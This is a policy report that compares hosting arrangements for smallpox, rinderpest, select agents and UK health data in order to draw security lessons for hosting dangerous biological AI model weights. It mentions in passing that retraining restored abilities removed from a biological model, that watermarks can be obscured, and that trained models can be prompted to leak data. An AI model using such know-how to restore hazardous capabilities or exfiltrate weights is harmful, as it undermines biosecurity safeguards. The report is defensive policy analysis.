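Rinderpest, or cattle plague, killed 80% to 90% of animals in herds with no immunity. The last outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and in 2011 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, then called OIE) declared the disease eradicated. Vaccination had stopped, so cattle everywhere were becoming susceptible again.

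In *Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era*, Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues (2013) tried to find out who still had the virus. In May 2011 they sent online questionnaires in six languages to 192 national veterinary authorities and 126 laboratories, and asked both groups to forward the laboratory version to other laboratories that might hold samples. Replies came from 81 authorities and 100 laboratories. Together with an earlier survey by FAO and OIE, unpublished reports and direct conversations with laboratory staff, these replies gave them information on 150 of 198 countries.

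They identified 44 laboratories in 35 countries that held the virus. Extrapolating to countries for which they had no information, they estimated that 41 countries held it, with a plausible range of 37 to 47. Most holdings were vaccine strains, weakened so that they do not normally spread between animals. Eleven countries held field strains, which do spread, and incomplete answers suggested that three more might hold them.

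Many of these laboratories had modest security. Of the 12 laboratories that held field strains and whose biosafety level was known, two worked at level 2 or lower, although the new international standards required level 3. Only 9 of 23 laboratories said they had given their veterinary authority an inventory, and 3 said they needed the authority's permission to work with the virus. Fourteen authorities said they had a complete, up-to-date inventory for their country, but the researchers compared these claims with the laboratories' answers and found that six of the 14 had left out at least one type of virus.

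The researchers thought their total was probably too low. Staff who had never studied rinderpest might have old samples they had told no one about, and a survey passed from one laboratory to the next could easily miss them. *Transboundary Animal Diseases, an Overview of 17 Diseases* gives a different figure for 2011, 55 laboratories in the same number of countries. The number of laboratories holding the virus at the start of the consolidation was therefore uncertain.

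The same overview ranks accidental use of laboratory stocks first among the ways the disease could return, ahead of routes such as deliberate use, old vaccine, sources in the environment and biological warfare. Fournié and colleagues questioned field veterinarians about the vaccine. Of the 70 who replied, 36% thought that someone might use it for routine vaccination in their region within five years, although the new rules allowed it only to control a confirmed outbreak. Some of the people most likely to come across old vaccine evidently did not know that the rules had changed.

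### How FAO and WOAH approve holders

FAO and WOAH approve particular facilities to hold rinderpest virus and press everyone else to destroy their samples or hand them over. The host country's delegate to WOAH must support a laboratory's application. A joint committee then reviews the laboratory's documents and experts inspect the site, as *Assessment of the control measures of category A diseases* explains. If the committee is satisfied, WOAH's member states vote on the designation and FAO takes equivalent action. Approval normally lasts three years. WOAH (2019) provides for immediate suspension if a facility can't show that it meets the conditions.

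Approved facilities must keep an inventory that FAO and WOAH can see, report every year and allow inspections at their own expense. They need permission to work with the virus or ship it, and they must work towards an ever smaller inventory. They must also accept samples that other countries want to store or destroy. This last duty goes further than the smallpox arrangements, because it gives every other laboratory somewhere to send its samples.

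The number of laboratories holding rinderpest virus fell slowly. *Identifying and Reducing Remaining Stocks of Rinderpest Virus* (Hamilton, Visser and colleagues, 2015), written by staff at OIE (now WOAH), described the number of facilities still holding the virus as unacceptably high. In 2016, 22 facilities in 21 countries held it, and FAO and OIE had approved only five of them. Inspectors couldn't travel during the pandemic, so WOAH extended the approvals for a year based on written reports (WOAH, 2022). *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2022) counted 14 institutions known to have the virus.

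WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026), a draft resolution to renew approvals for three years, lists the eight facilities now approved, two in Japan and one each in Ethiopia, China, India, the United States, Britain and France. Six may hold the virus, while the French facility and one of the Japanese ones may hold only vaccine and the material for making it. The American facility is at the Kansas laboratory whose estimated risk of a leak is disputed.

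WOAH now counts only rinderpest vaccines and vaccine materials as essential, and wants its members to destroy everything else, including field strains. In 2015, FAO and WOAH (then called OIE) launched a "sequence and destroy" programme so that laboratories could give up their samples while scientists kept the ability to recover the virus if needed. *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates* describes how the Pirbright Institute in England, a centre of rinderpest research since the 1960s, sequenced its archived samples before destroying them. Pirbright remains an approved facility and can still take in samples from other countries.

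For rinderpest, the programme settled the dispute that has kept the smallpox stocks from being destroyed, because laboratories no longer had to choose between safety and future research. But it replaced frozen samples with sequences in computer files, and *Transboundary Animal Diseases* notes the irony that the advances in synthetic biology that made destroying the samples more acceptable may also have raised the risk of the disease returning.

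### What carries over to model weights

The most important difference between viruses and models is that officials can take a virus back. Once a laboratory has sent its vials to Atlanta and witnesses have watched it destroy any that remain, it no longer has the virus. When a laboratory deletes its copy of a model, other copies may remain on a backup drive or a former employee's laptop, and nobody can inspect every computer. Virus stocks can't be tracked perfectly either, since a worker could take a trace of a sample and grow more without anyone noticing. But that is harder than copying a file to a storage device, because it requires a laboratory and skill and puts the worker at risk of infection.

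For this reason, the smallpox approach of starting with 75 holders and working down to two cannot be used for model weights. If 75 institutions had each held a full copy for a few years, closing 73 of them would reduce the chance of future thefts but do nothing about copies already stolen. The developer has to limit the number of hosts before the first copy leaves its own computers. It can start with one host and add a second later, but going back to one is much harder.

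The findings about inventories also apply to model weights, and they matter more there. Six of 14 veterinary authorities were wrong about the virus in their own country, and the US government did not know about vials on its own research campus. Forgotten copies of a model are likely to be at least as common, because researchers routinely save a model many times during training and copy it between machines. Computers do let a host store the weights in a single system that records every access, as CDC's database does for vials, but this works only if the weights were never stored anywhere else.

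Rinderpest officials also approved some sites for vaccine only and others for the virus, which suggests a similar division for biological models. A developer could widely distribute a version trained without dangerous viral data and keep the full version at one or two hosts. However, a vaccine strain can, in principle, mutate and regain the ability to spread, and further training restored some of the ability that Evo 2's developers had left out. Restoring a model seems the bigger worry, because someone can do it deliberately and in private.

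Keeping a virus in two laboratories makes research much harder, because scientists can work with it only there. In 2018 WHO approved only ten continuing projects with live smallpox virus. Scientists can use a model in an enclave from anywhere, so limiting the number of hosts need not restrict access nearly as much. This strengthens the case for few sites. However, a popular model could attract thousands of applications, and neither smallpox centre has had to review requests on that scale.

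The argument from distrust only partly applies to AI models. Two rival governments might each refuse to depend on a model that the other controls, and giving each a host would solve that problem, though it would require a second copy. But the smallpox arrangement works partly because inspectors can compare samples with an inventory, whereas neither government could check that the other had not made extra copies of the weights or retrained the model for military use. The practice of inviting each holder to observe the other's inspections would still be useful, and could extend to security tests and access logs.

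Inspections every two years would be too rare for a model host. WHO can rely on them because a stolen vial would be missing from the inventory at the next check, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place. The host would need to monitor access continuously and let outside auditors read the logs at any time. Because the logs would cover every session, those auditors could see more of the daily work than WHO's inspectors, who arrive when the laboratory is closed.

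The ability to recreate a model limits the value of controlling where it is hosted, at least as much as the ability to recreate a virus limits the value of guarding it. A competent team can rebuild a model from its training data, so hosts need to protect the most dangerous data as well as the weights, much as WHO's rules cover variola DNA as well as the virus. Other developers may still collect similar data themselves, and more of them will be able to afford the training as computing gets cheaper. Hosting a model at one or two sites can delay its spread, but the length of the delay depends on how hard the model is to rebuild.

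## Dangerous pathogens in US laboratories: many sites under one regulator

WHO restricted the smallpox virus to two laboratories, but universities, companies and government agencies in the United States keep other dangerous pathogens at hundreds of sites under the same federal rules. The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces those rules, is probably the closest existing example of federated hosting for hazardous biological material.

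A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list includes anthrax bacteria, the toxin ricin, and the Ebola, smallpox and rinderpest viruses. Two agencies run the programme. CDC handles agents that threaten people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, handles those that threaten animals or plants. They share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals, such as anthrax.

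### How the programme works

The rules date from 1996, when Congress acted after someone unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. At first only laboratories that transferred agents had to register. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed or used an agent, and restricted who could have access.

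To work with select agents, an institution tells CDC or APHIS which ones it wants, what work it plans, which rooms it will use and who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years. The institution must name an official responsible for compliance, write safety and security plans, and keep records of its training and stocks. It needs permission before it moves a sample to another site. If it leaves the programme, it must prove that it has destroyed or transferred all its stocks.

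The FBI checks each person on the list by searching electronic records for anything that bars them by law, such as a conviction for a serious crime, unlawful drug use or illegal presence in the country. An approval lasts three years and can cover work at several institutions.

Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and they normally visit at least once between renewals, which happen every three years. A simple laboratory may take one inspector a day to inspect, while a large site can take ten inspectors two weeks. Institutions must immediately report any theft, loss or release. Releases include a worker's exposure as well as an escape from containment, so a scratch from an infected animal must be reported.

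Of the four hosting functions, the programme therefore distributes storage and centralizes vetting. It also controls what leaves a site by requiring approval for every transfer. Institutions and federal inspectors share the monitoring. Each institution keeps its own inventory, and inspectors check it from time to time.

### What the records show

At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions, of which 119 held Tier 1 agents, those with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). It had approved 8,902 people for access and carried out 196 inspections during the year. FBI checks that year identified 18 people whom the law barred from access. The program's previous report gives figures on incidents in 2023 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2024).

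| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions at year end | 226 | 230 |
| Reports of theft | 0 | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 8 | 9 |
| Reports of release | 215 | 273 |

The number of institutions has fallen by about a fifth from 291 in 2015, despite a small rise in 2024. Approved transfers between sites halved over the same period, from 463 to 231. The three institutions that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, so the decline looks more like laboratories dropping old work than deliberate consolidation.

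Eight of the nine losses reported in 2024 were errors in the records, such as a vial that staff had used up without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the institution found its missing material. Of the 273 reports of releases, 190 came from laboratories outside the programme. Many hospital and diagnostic laboratories find out that a patient's sample contains a select agent only after staff have handled it on an open bench. These unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release. Nobody fell ill in 2024, though one worker had in 2023.

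GAO was told that nobody had reported a theft between 2003, when reporting became mandatory, and 2017. That record gives a rough upper limit on the yearly chance of a theft at one laboratory. If the 276 laboratories registered in late 2016 had operated for all 14 years, they would total nearly 3,900 laboratory-years. For an event that never happened in that time, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the total, or about 0.08% a year. That is less than half the rate Klotz and Sylvester calculated for undetected infections.

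However, this ceiling covers only thefts that somebody noticed. Experts told GAO that a worker could take a little material from a vial and grow more elsewhere, and that counting vials would not reveal the theft.

### The anthrax letters and the insider problem

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Scientists identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which suggested that they came from a laboratory. Scientists could not tell which one from the strain alone, because Army scientists had shared it with colleagues in the United States and abroad.

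Researchers then grew spores from the letters on plates and noticed a few unusual-looking colonies, which they sequenced to find the mutations responsible. A flask of spores pooled from many batches can contain a distinctive mixture of such mutants, so the mixture might identify where the spores came from. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from about twenty laboratories and tested them for four of the mutations. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced all eight to a flask labelled RMR-1029 at the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

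The flask held spores from dozens of batches, some grown at Fort Detrick and others at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah. Scientists used the spores to test vaccines, and some went to other researchers. Even a perfect genetic match to the flask or cultures grown from it would therefore have left many people who could have taken spores. Investigators had to rule people out with laboratory records, interviews and other ordinary detective work.

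In 2011 a National Research Council committee that had reviewed the science at the FBI's request concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source, but the committee thought the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. One reason was that the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, which the investigators had not fully explored. The letter spores could not have come straight from the flask, so if it was the source, somebody must have grown at least one more batch. The committee did not consider whether any particular person was guilty.

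Prosecutors blamed Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist who looked after the flask. He killed himself in 2008 before they charged him, so no court tested their case. If they were right, the attacker was the person responsible for keeping the material safe, so locks and fences would not have stopped him.

The FBI checks that Congress required after the attacks would not reliably catch such a person either. A records search can identify people whose past disqualifies them, but not someone with a clean record who later decides to steal. Institutions with Tier 1 agents must now also assess whether staff remain suitable, which depends on colleagues noticing a change and reporting it. The risk of theft also grows with the number of people approved. If one approved person in 10,000 stole an agent each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year among 8,902 people would be about 59%.

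A network of model hosts would also struggle to trace a theft, because investigators could not tell from identical copies which site had leaked. A developer could make small, harmless changes to each host's weights so that a stolen copy could be matched to its source. A thief might obscure this mark by training the model further. The mark would also identify only the site, so hosts would still need access logs to find the person responsible.

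### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway also supplied killed anthrax spores, which other laboratories used to develop detectors and diagnostic tests. Its staff exposed live spores to gamma radiation, tested a portion to see if any would still grow, and shipped the rest as harmless. In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland found live spores in one of the shipped samples.

The Defense Department first announced that suspect samples had gone to laboratories in nine states and to an air base in South Korea. The number rose as officials traced older shipments and found that some recipients had passed material on. The final count was 194 laboratories in all fifty states and several other countries. GAO puts the total at nearly 200 over 12 years and reports that nobody became infected.

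The Defense Department's reviewers found live spores in 17 of the 33 batches still in storage at Dugway. They could not identify a single cause, but the department's laboratories had each set their own radiation dose and tests because there was no agreed standard. Testing a small portion of a batch can also miss live spores when few survive. If a batch contains ten live spores and staff test 5% of it, they have about a 40% chance of picking up at least one.

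The programme's safeguards didn't help the recipients, because the spores were labelled as dead. Killed spores are not a select agent, so laboratories could receive them without registration, FBI checks or high containment. All 194 sites failed together because they had the same supplier, whereas the breach formula would count them as 194 separate chances of failure.

Federal inspectors had not tested the process used to kill the pathogens. GAO was told that the programme leaves laboratories to verify their own procedures, and some experts thought that its lack of attention to these procedures had contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) examined how often pathogens had survived attempts to kill them. The programme knew of ten such incidents from 2003 to 2015, but the true number was unknown, partly because its reporting forms had no question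 about them. In January 2017 the programme introduced requirements for laboratories to validate these procedures.

A developer who removes dangerous abilities from a model and then distributes it could repeat Dugway's mistake. If the removal is incomplete, every recipient has a dangerous model and no reason to guard against it. The obvious precaution is to have someone other than the developer try to restore the removed abilities before the model is distributed.

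### Uneven oversight

The common rules set a minimum, and some sites went well beyond it. In 2008 GAO compared perimeter security at the country's five maximum-containment laboratories. Three had nearly all the controls GAO looked for, because the federal agencies that owned or controlled those laboratories imposed requirements beyond the select agent rules. CDC had approved the other two despite their weaker security. In 2010 President Obama ordered federal agencies to set physical security standards for the agents most open to misuse, and they did so in 2012 by creating Tier 1.

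CDC and APHIS, which regulate these laboratories, also own some of them, so they agreed that each would lead inspections of the other's. But in 2015 APHIS led at least three inspections of laboratories that its parent department owned or ran. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked a change to the agreement. Programme officials defended basing the regulator in the two agencies, saying that inspectors could get advice from CDC and APHIS scientists and respond quickly to accidents. Great Britain instead puts an independent health and safety agency in charge.

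Many of the experts and laboratory staff whom GAO consulted also thought inspectors spent their time badly. They described long checks of vial counts and reviews of paperwork to confirm that "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. APHIS officials replied that Congress had created the programme to prevent theft and terrorism, and that checking for a lock on a door is much easier than judging whether somebody works safely.

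CDC and APHIS agreed with all 11 recommendations that GAO made in 2017, and GAO has since closed them as implemented. The two agencies wrote a joint procedure for inspecting each other's laboratories and commissioned an outside review of the programme's independence. By 2020 they were also scheduling inspections by risk, using scores for what each institution holds and how well it has complied. In 2016, GAO had also made 33 recommendations to improve policies and oversight at federal departments that run their own laboratories. Six departments generally agreed, while two replied that some of the recommendations needed no further action.

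### Whether more laboratories mean more risk

The number of laboratories equipped for dangerous pathogens grew quickly after 2001 because several agencies paid for new ones at the same time. The Scientist reported that CDC had 1,362 biosafety level 3 laboratories on its register in 2008, many more than the number of registered institutions because one institution can have many laboratories. Other biosafety level 3 laboratories worked only with pathogens that are not select agents, and no federal agency knew how many of these laboratories existed.

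GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) examined this growth. Officials and experts agreed that every such laboratory carries some risk, which implies that each new one adds to the total unless it replaces others or makes them safer. GAO found that no agency was responsible for determining the combined risk, or able to do so. Nor could any agency tell whether the country had too many laboratories or too few, since each had considered only its own needs. GAO recommended that a single body be responsible for answering both questions. The White House made similar proposals in 2015, which GAO thought would meet part of its recommendation if carried out.

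The later fall in the number of registered institutions should have reduced the total risk, but probably not by much. If each site had a 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, going from 291 sites to 230 would lower the chance of at least one breach that year from 25% to 21%. The real reduction may be smaller, because institutions that give up their registration probably had little material or had stopped using it.

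### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since the current rules began in 2003, officials have learned at least 100 times of select agents in places that never registered them. The best-known example is the forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland. In January 2024 the agencies proposed a duty to report such discoveries and new requirements for checking high-containment facilities (Federal Register, 2024). They published final rules that December, and a revised list of agents took effect on 16 January 2025.

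The new list no longer includes the three species of *Brucella* bacteria, which had been the agents most often registered with CDC. Some institutions may therefore leave the programme while still holding the same pathogens, so the next fall in the number of registered institutions will be hard to interpret.

In July 2026 the government also announced a new policy on high-risk research. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, it replaces earlier frameworks with one based on an experiment's possible consequences rather than a limited list of pathogens. Researchers, institutions and agencies must assess the risk before the government awards money. A test based on consequences suits biological AI models better than a list, because a model can be dangerous without containing any listed pathogen. However, a rule tied to federal funding may miss work that companies pay for themselves.

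Equipment can also carry a hazard outside the network. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released on 1 October 2026, calls for action on the biosecurity risks of how federal agencies dispose of laboratory equipment, which they can donate or sell. A model host has the same problem with old disks and servers, and should destroy any that have held weights.

### What common rules made equal

The programme has largely equalised vetting. A person faces the same FBI check at a small company as at a famous university, so somebody whom the law bars cannot look for a more lenient site. If ten hosts each made their own decision, a rejected applicant could try the others. The drawback of a single check is that a wrongly barred scientist can only appeal. Four people appealed in 2024 and none succeeded, which may mean that the checks are accurate or that appeals are hard to win.

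Rules on reporting and transfers also apply everywhere, which gives the regulator a national picture that no single site could assemble. But the rules have not made every site equally competent. Dugway was a registered, experienced laboratory, yet its written procedures did not work. This suggests that inspectors should test each model host's enclave by attacking it and trying to smuggle weights out, since a written security plan is little evidence that the security works.

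Having one regulator also means that a single failure can weaken oversight of every site at once. When federal funding lapsed in autumn 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program had limited staff and operations for 43 days, while the laboratories still held their pathogens. It issued 88% of that year's inspection reports on time, down from 100% in each of the previous three years. A late report on a laboratory may do little harm, but if nobody read a model host's access logs for six weeks, a thief could have enough time to finish copying the weights.

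Central oversight is fairly cheap. In 2016 CDC and APHIS spent about $26.5 million overseeing 276 institutions, or roughly $96,000 each. At that rate, overseeing twenty model hosts would cost about $2 million a year. Continuous monitoring and realistic attack tests would cost more, and each host would still have to pay for its own security.

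## British health data: from downloaded copies to a few secure platforms

The US select agent programme leaves dangerous pathogens at hundreds of sites and tries to hold every site to one standard. British health researchers, by contrast, have been moving from thousands of downloaded copies of patient data to a few secure platforms that they log in to. Health records are a closer analogy to model weights than pathogens are, because someone can copy a file in minutes and leave the original in place.

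### The Goldacre Review

In February 2021 the British government asked Ben Goldacre, a doctor and researcher at the University of Oxford, to work out how researchers could use National Health Service (NHS) records more widely and more safely. His team interviewed more than 300 people and made 185 recommendations, according to the Bennett Institute's *Goldacre Review outlines how to achieve better broader and safer use* (2022).

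At the time, NHS bodies often sent researchers copies of records with the names replaced by codes, a method called pseudonymisation. Someone who already knows a few facts about a person, such as their age and the month of an operation, may be able to find that person's record and read the rest of it. *Goldacre Report*, a researcher's summary (Butler, 2022), lists a recommendation that all NHS policies acknowledge the shortcomings of pseudonymisation.

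In *Better, Broader, Safer*, Goldacre and Morley (2022) recommended building a small number of secure platforms and making them the normal way to analyse patient records. They wanted few platforms because each new one repeats the cost of building and running a secure system. Few people have the skills to do that well, so spreading them across many platforms leaves some platforms weaker than others. Splitting one security budget among twenty model hosts creates the same problem.

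The think tank Future Care Capital noted that the Review made an exception for patients who had consented to their data going elsewhere. UK Biobank, the country's best-known store of health data for research, relies on such consent, so the rule did not clearly apply to it. Goldacre also had a stake in the question, because his institute runs the OpenSAFELY enclave.

### A dozen NHS platforms

In 2022, the government announced £200 million for health data platforms. NHS England now runs a national secure data environment, the NHS's term for an enclave, and regional partnerships run eleven more. Because each regional platform mainly holds records from its own area, a breach at one would expose the records of only part of the population.

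It is debatable whether twelve is a small number. A researcher studying a rare disease needs patients from every region, and may have to satisfy several hosts with different forms and committees. Health Data Research UK, a national research institute, had already complained in *Health Data Research UK's response to the publication of the Goldacre Review* (2022) that separate institutions held many unconnected datasets. Having twelve platforms reduces that problem but does not remove it.

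Others worried about too much central control. A 2022 letter in a journal for family doctors, *New initiatives in the English NHS to invest more in health data*, welcomed the Review but objected that the government was treating data sharing as a technical transaction. The letter suggested that the plans would be more likely to succeed if clinicians whom patients knew and trusted endorsed them. There was reason to worry, because an earlier attempt to collect family doctors' records centrally, called care.data, had collapsed in 2016 after public objections.

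To address the fragmentation, the government announced a Health Data Research Service in 2025 with the Wellcome Trust, a research charity. The service is meant to give researchers a single way to access national data. It is still new, and *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, points out that it has funding for only five years. That is a short time for a host that researchers are supposed to rely on, and even less adequate for a host of model weights, which stay dangerous for as long as the model is useful to an attacker.

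Of the four hosting functions, the new service would centralize part of approval and could leave storage where it is. A network of model hosts could do the same.

### UK Biobank's twelve years of downloads

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. In June 2026 it published a detailed report on its security, written by an oversight committee that its board had set up (UK Biobank, 2026).

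When the charity opened its data to researchers in 2012, its staff checked each applicant and project, the applicant's institution signed a contract, and the researchers downloaded the data to their own computers. They had to delete it when their three-year projects ended. By mid-2024 more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

UK Biobank considered this arrangement consistent with the Five Safes. It relied on the contract for safe settings and reviewed researchers' published papers for safe outputs. Neither check could reveal a forgotten copy on a laptop. The committee counted about 1,500 institutions that had permission to download data before the rules changed in 2024, and about 700 that had never confirmed deleting their copies, although their contracts had expired. If each of 1,500 institutions had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least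 one leak that year would be 78%.

Copies leaked, mostly by accident. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data with it to public sites such as GitHub. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that a Guardian investigation in March 2026 found this had happened dozens of times. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. A reporter found a consenting volunteer's records using only the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

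After the Guardian's article, UK Biobank's chief executive, Sir Rory Collins, told participants that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will (Collins, 2026). The test does not contradict him, because the volunteer cooperated. But a person who quietly looks up a colleague's diagnoses has no reason to tell UK Biobank, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

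UK Biobank then tightened its rules. Its *Use of third-party code-sharing repositories* gave researchers until 30 April 2026 to search their old code for participants' data, and now requires them to run an auditing tool before they publish anything new on GitHub. Researchers who break the rules can be permanently banned. The charity also suspended a major US university because one of the university's researchers had been careless.

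### One platform with no check on the way out

UK Biobank started its online Research Analysis Platform as much because of the size of its data as for security. Its volunteers' genome sequences fill petabytes, too much for most universities to download. The platform opened to all approved researchers in 2021, and DNAnexus, the US company that runs it, counted more than 5,000 users after two years. UK Biobank now says 22,000 researchers use its data.

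Until 2024, researchers could still download all UK Biobank data except the genome sequences. UK Biobank then stopped most downloads and made the platform the only way to get new data. Scientists who analyse medical images objected because the platform lacked the tools they needed, and about 200 institutions still had exemptions in 2026. Existing projects could also keep their copies until their contracts ended. About 3,000 projects held copies at the time of the switch, and about 1,200 still did in April 2026.

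The new platform had a serious gap because nobody checked the files that researchers downloaded. UK Biobank blocked downloads of every file it supplied, but researchers need to take out charts and tables for their papers, so the platform let them download any file they had made themselves. A user could open a protected table, change it slightly, save it as a result and download it. The only safeguards against this were the contract and a training course.

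medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (March 2026) says that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment, apparently without output checking, and that nobody had independently assessed it. In 2025, NHS England and the government had insisted that records from family doctors stay off the platform until it had output checks. This was probably the most effective control in the arrangement, because the supplier kept the data until the host was ready. A developer could likewise withhold a model's weights until a host's enclave had passed an attack test.

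### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer data on individual participants.

In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) said that at least one of the three datasets seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers. None contained names or addresses. Alibaba removed the listings and did not believe anyone had bought the data. However, a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract, so at least one seller could supply data.

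UK Biobank gives every approved project its own participant codes, which made the data easier to trace than the anthrax spores of 2001. Staff could compare the codes in a seller's screenshot with their own records and see which project had received them. They linked the first listing to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate had used a registered colleague's login, and another to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had done the same.

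In the third case, the codes in the screenshot belonged to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller had gone to a different project, led from Shanghai. UK Biobank could not explain this mismatch when its committee reported. In a separate case, UK Biobank could not match a sample from a Chinese training company to any one project.

UK Biobank believes all three sellers' data came from the platform rather than from older downloads. This is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. The committee relied on what the institutions told it and could not verify most of it. The Second Xiangya project also held data it had downloaded before 2024. UK Biobank was still reviewing the platform's logs, which go back only to mid-2024 and may have gaps.

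If UK Biobank is right, a centralized host failed here. The data and the vetting were both centralized, but two of the people who took the data had never been vetted. The number of users mattered more than the number of sites. If one user in 10,000 misused the data each year, the rate used above for pathogen workers, the chance of at least one misuse among 22,000 users in a year would be 89%.

### Closing the platform and reopening it

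On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone. Staff began at 10:45 a.m. so that they could finish before the minister spoke, which they expected at 11:15. No one could have recalled the downloaded copies that quickly. The last contracts covering them run until April 2027, and UK Biobank must then check that people have deleted the data.

The drawback of a single platform was that everyone lost access at once, including the great majority who had followed the rules. The closure ended analyses that were still running, and researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines and grant milestones. UK Biobank first told them to expect access again in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later promised a phased reopening from September and added six months to every project, but users were still asking for news in mid-September. Groups with older downloads could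 presumably carry on working, even though downloaded copies were less secure.

Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, reports that an outside security firm had approved the platform by 22 October. UK Biobank was then waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that control NHS data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites users to discuss the staged reopening on 16 December, nearly eight months after the closure.

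The reopened platform will have two-factor login, automatic logouts after 15 minutes without activity, and limits on data transfers, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. Two-factor login protects against stolen passwords, but not against users who willingly share their codes. UK Biobank has also barred some researchers who had not removed participants' data from their private code repositories.

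The most important change is output checking. Under Collins's plan, users could at first export nothing. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over in 2027. UK Biobank estimated that checking everything by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff, roughly one for every 275 researchers. At that ratio, a biological model with 500 approved users would need about two checkers, and probably more because protein designs are harder to check than tables.

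The committee expects output checks to make a repeat impossible, which is too optimistic. A user can still photograph a screen or hide a small sample of data in a file that looks like a result. The committee itself mentions that if a researcher trains an AI model on the platform and takes it out, other people may be able to prompt the model into reproducing participants' records. This is harder to catch, because a checker cannot detect it by reading the weights. Hosts of pathogen data would face the same difficulty with any model that users train on that data.

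In July 2026 the government published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, the Department of Health and Social Care's guidance on how organisations should give approved users access to genomic data. UK Biobank hopes its platform will be ready for NHS England to assess as a secure data environment by the end of 2027.

### OpenSAFELY: sending the code to the data

Goldacre's group and its partners built OpenSAFELY in 2020 to study COVID-19. Most family doctors in England keep their records in software from one of two companies. OpenSAFELY leaves the records in those companies' secure systems and sends researchers' code there, which avoids both downloads and a new central store.

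A researcher writes the analysis on their own computer and tests it on invented records with the same structure as the real ones. When the code works, they submit it, and the platform runs it inside each company's system. The researcher never browses the real patients' records. Trained staff check the resulting tables for anything that could identify a person, such as a count of one or two patients, before releasing them. A public website lists every run on real data and links it to the project's code.

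Each company holds the records of different practices, but the software, project approval and log are shared. Researchers can analyse each company's records separately and combine the results, for example by adding the counts. A developer could not split a single biological model in this way.

The practice of submitting code would carry over more easily. A developer could give scientists a filtered version of a model on which to write and test their programs. The host would then run the finished program on the full model inside the enclave and check the output. The draft SL5 standard bans interactive coding near the weights, so it would force scientists to work in roughly this way. OpenSAFELY's users have shown that this approach is practical for planned studies of health records. It suits exploratory work less well, since a scientist who wants to see one result before choosing the next step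 must submit a new job each time.

### What auditors could see

| Arrangement | What the host could see | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank downloads, 2012 to 2024 | Contracts, yearly reports and published papers | Project summaries and published papers |
| UK Biobank platform, 2024 to April 2026 | The same, plus logs of activity on the platform | The same as before |
| UK Biobank platform with output checks | The same, plus each file before it leaves | No announced change |
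| OpenSAFELY | All code, every run and each result before release | Every run on real data, with the project's code |

Under the download system, UK Biobank relied on each institution to declare every year that it was following its contract. The committee's report calls these declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their data.

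The move to a platform gave UK Biobank far better records, but the charity made limited use of them. DNAnexus warned it about suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but only afterwards. UK Biobank also paid a company to watch the internet for stolen data, but neither the company nor the charity's other monitoring found the listings. The outside expert who advised the committee thought the charity might never have known without the anonymous email.

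OpenSAFELY's public log lets people with no connection to the host notice a strange project, so oversight doesn't depend on one organisation's staff. An organisation hosting hazardous biological models could not copy this completely, because published code might give attackers useful ideas. It could publish the name of each project, the institution behind it and the time of each run, and show the code only to auditors who have passed security checks.

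## Genomic data networks: common rules, separate hosts

UK Biobank sent out copies of its data for twelve years before moving researchers onto one platform. Many other collections of human genomes belong to networks in which separate institutions hold data under common rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) decides who may have its data, and an approved researcher's university then usually stores a copy. In the Federated European Genome-phenome Archive (Federated EGA), each country stores its own data and lists it in a shared catalogue.

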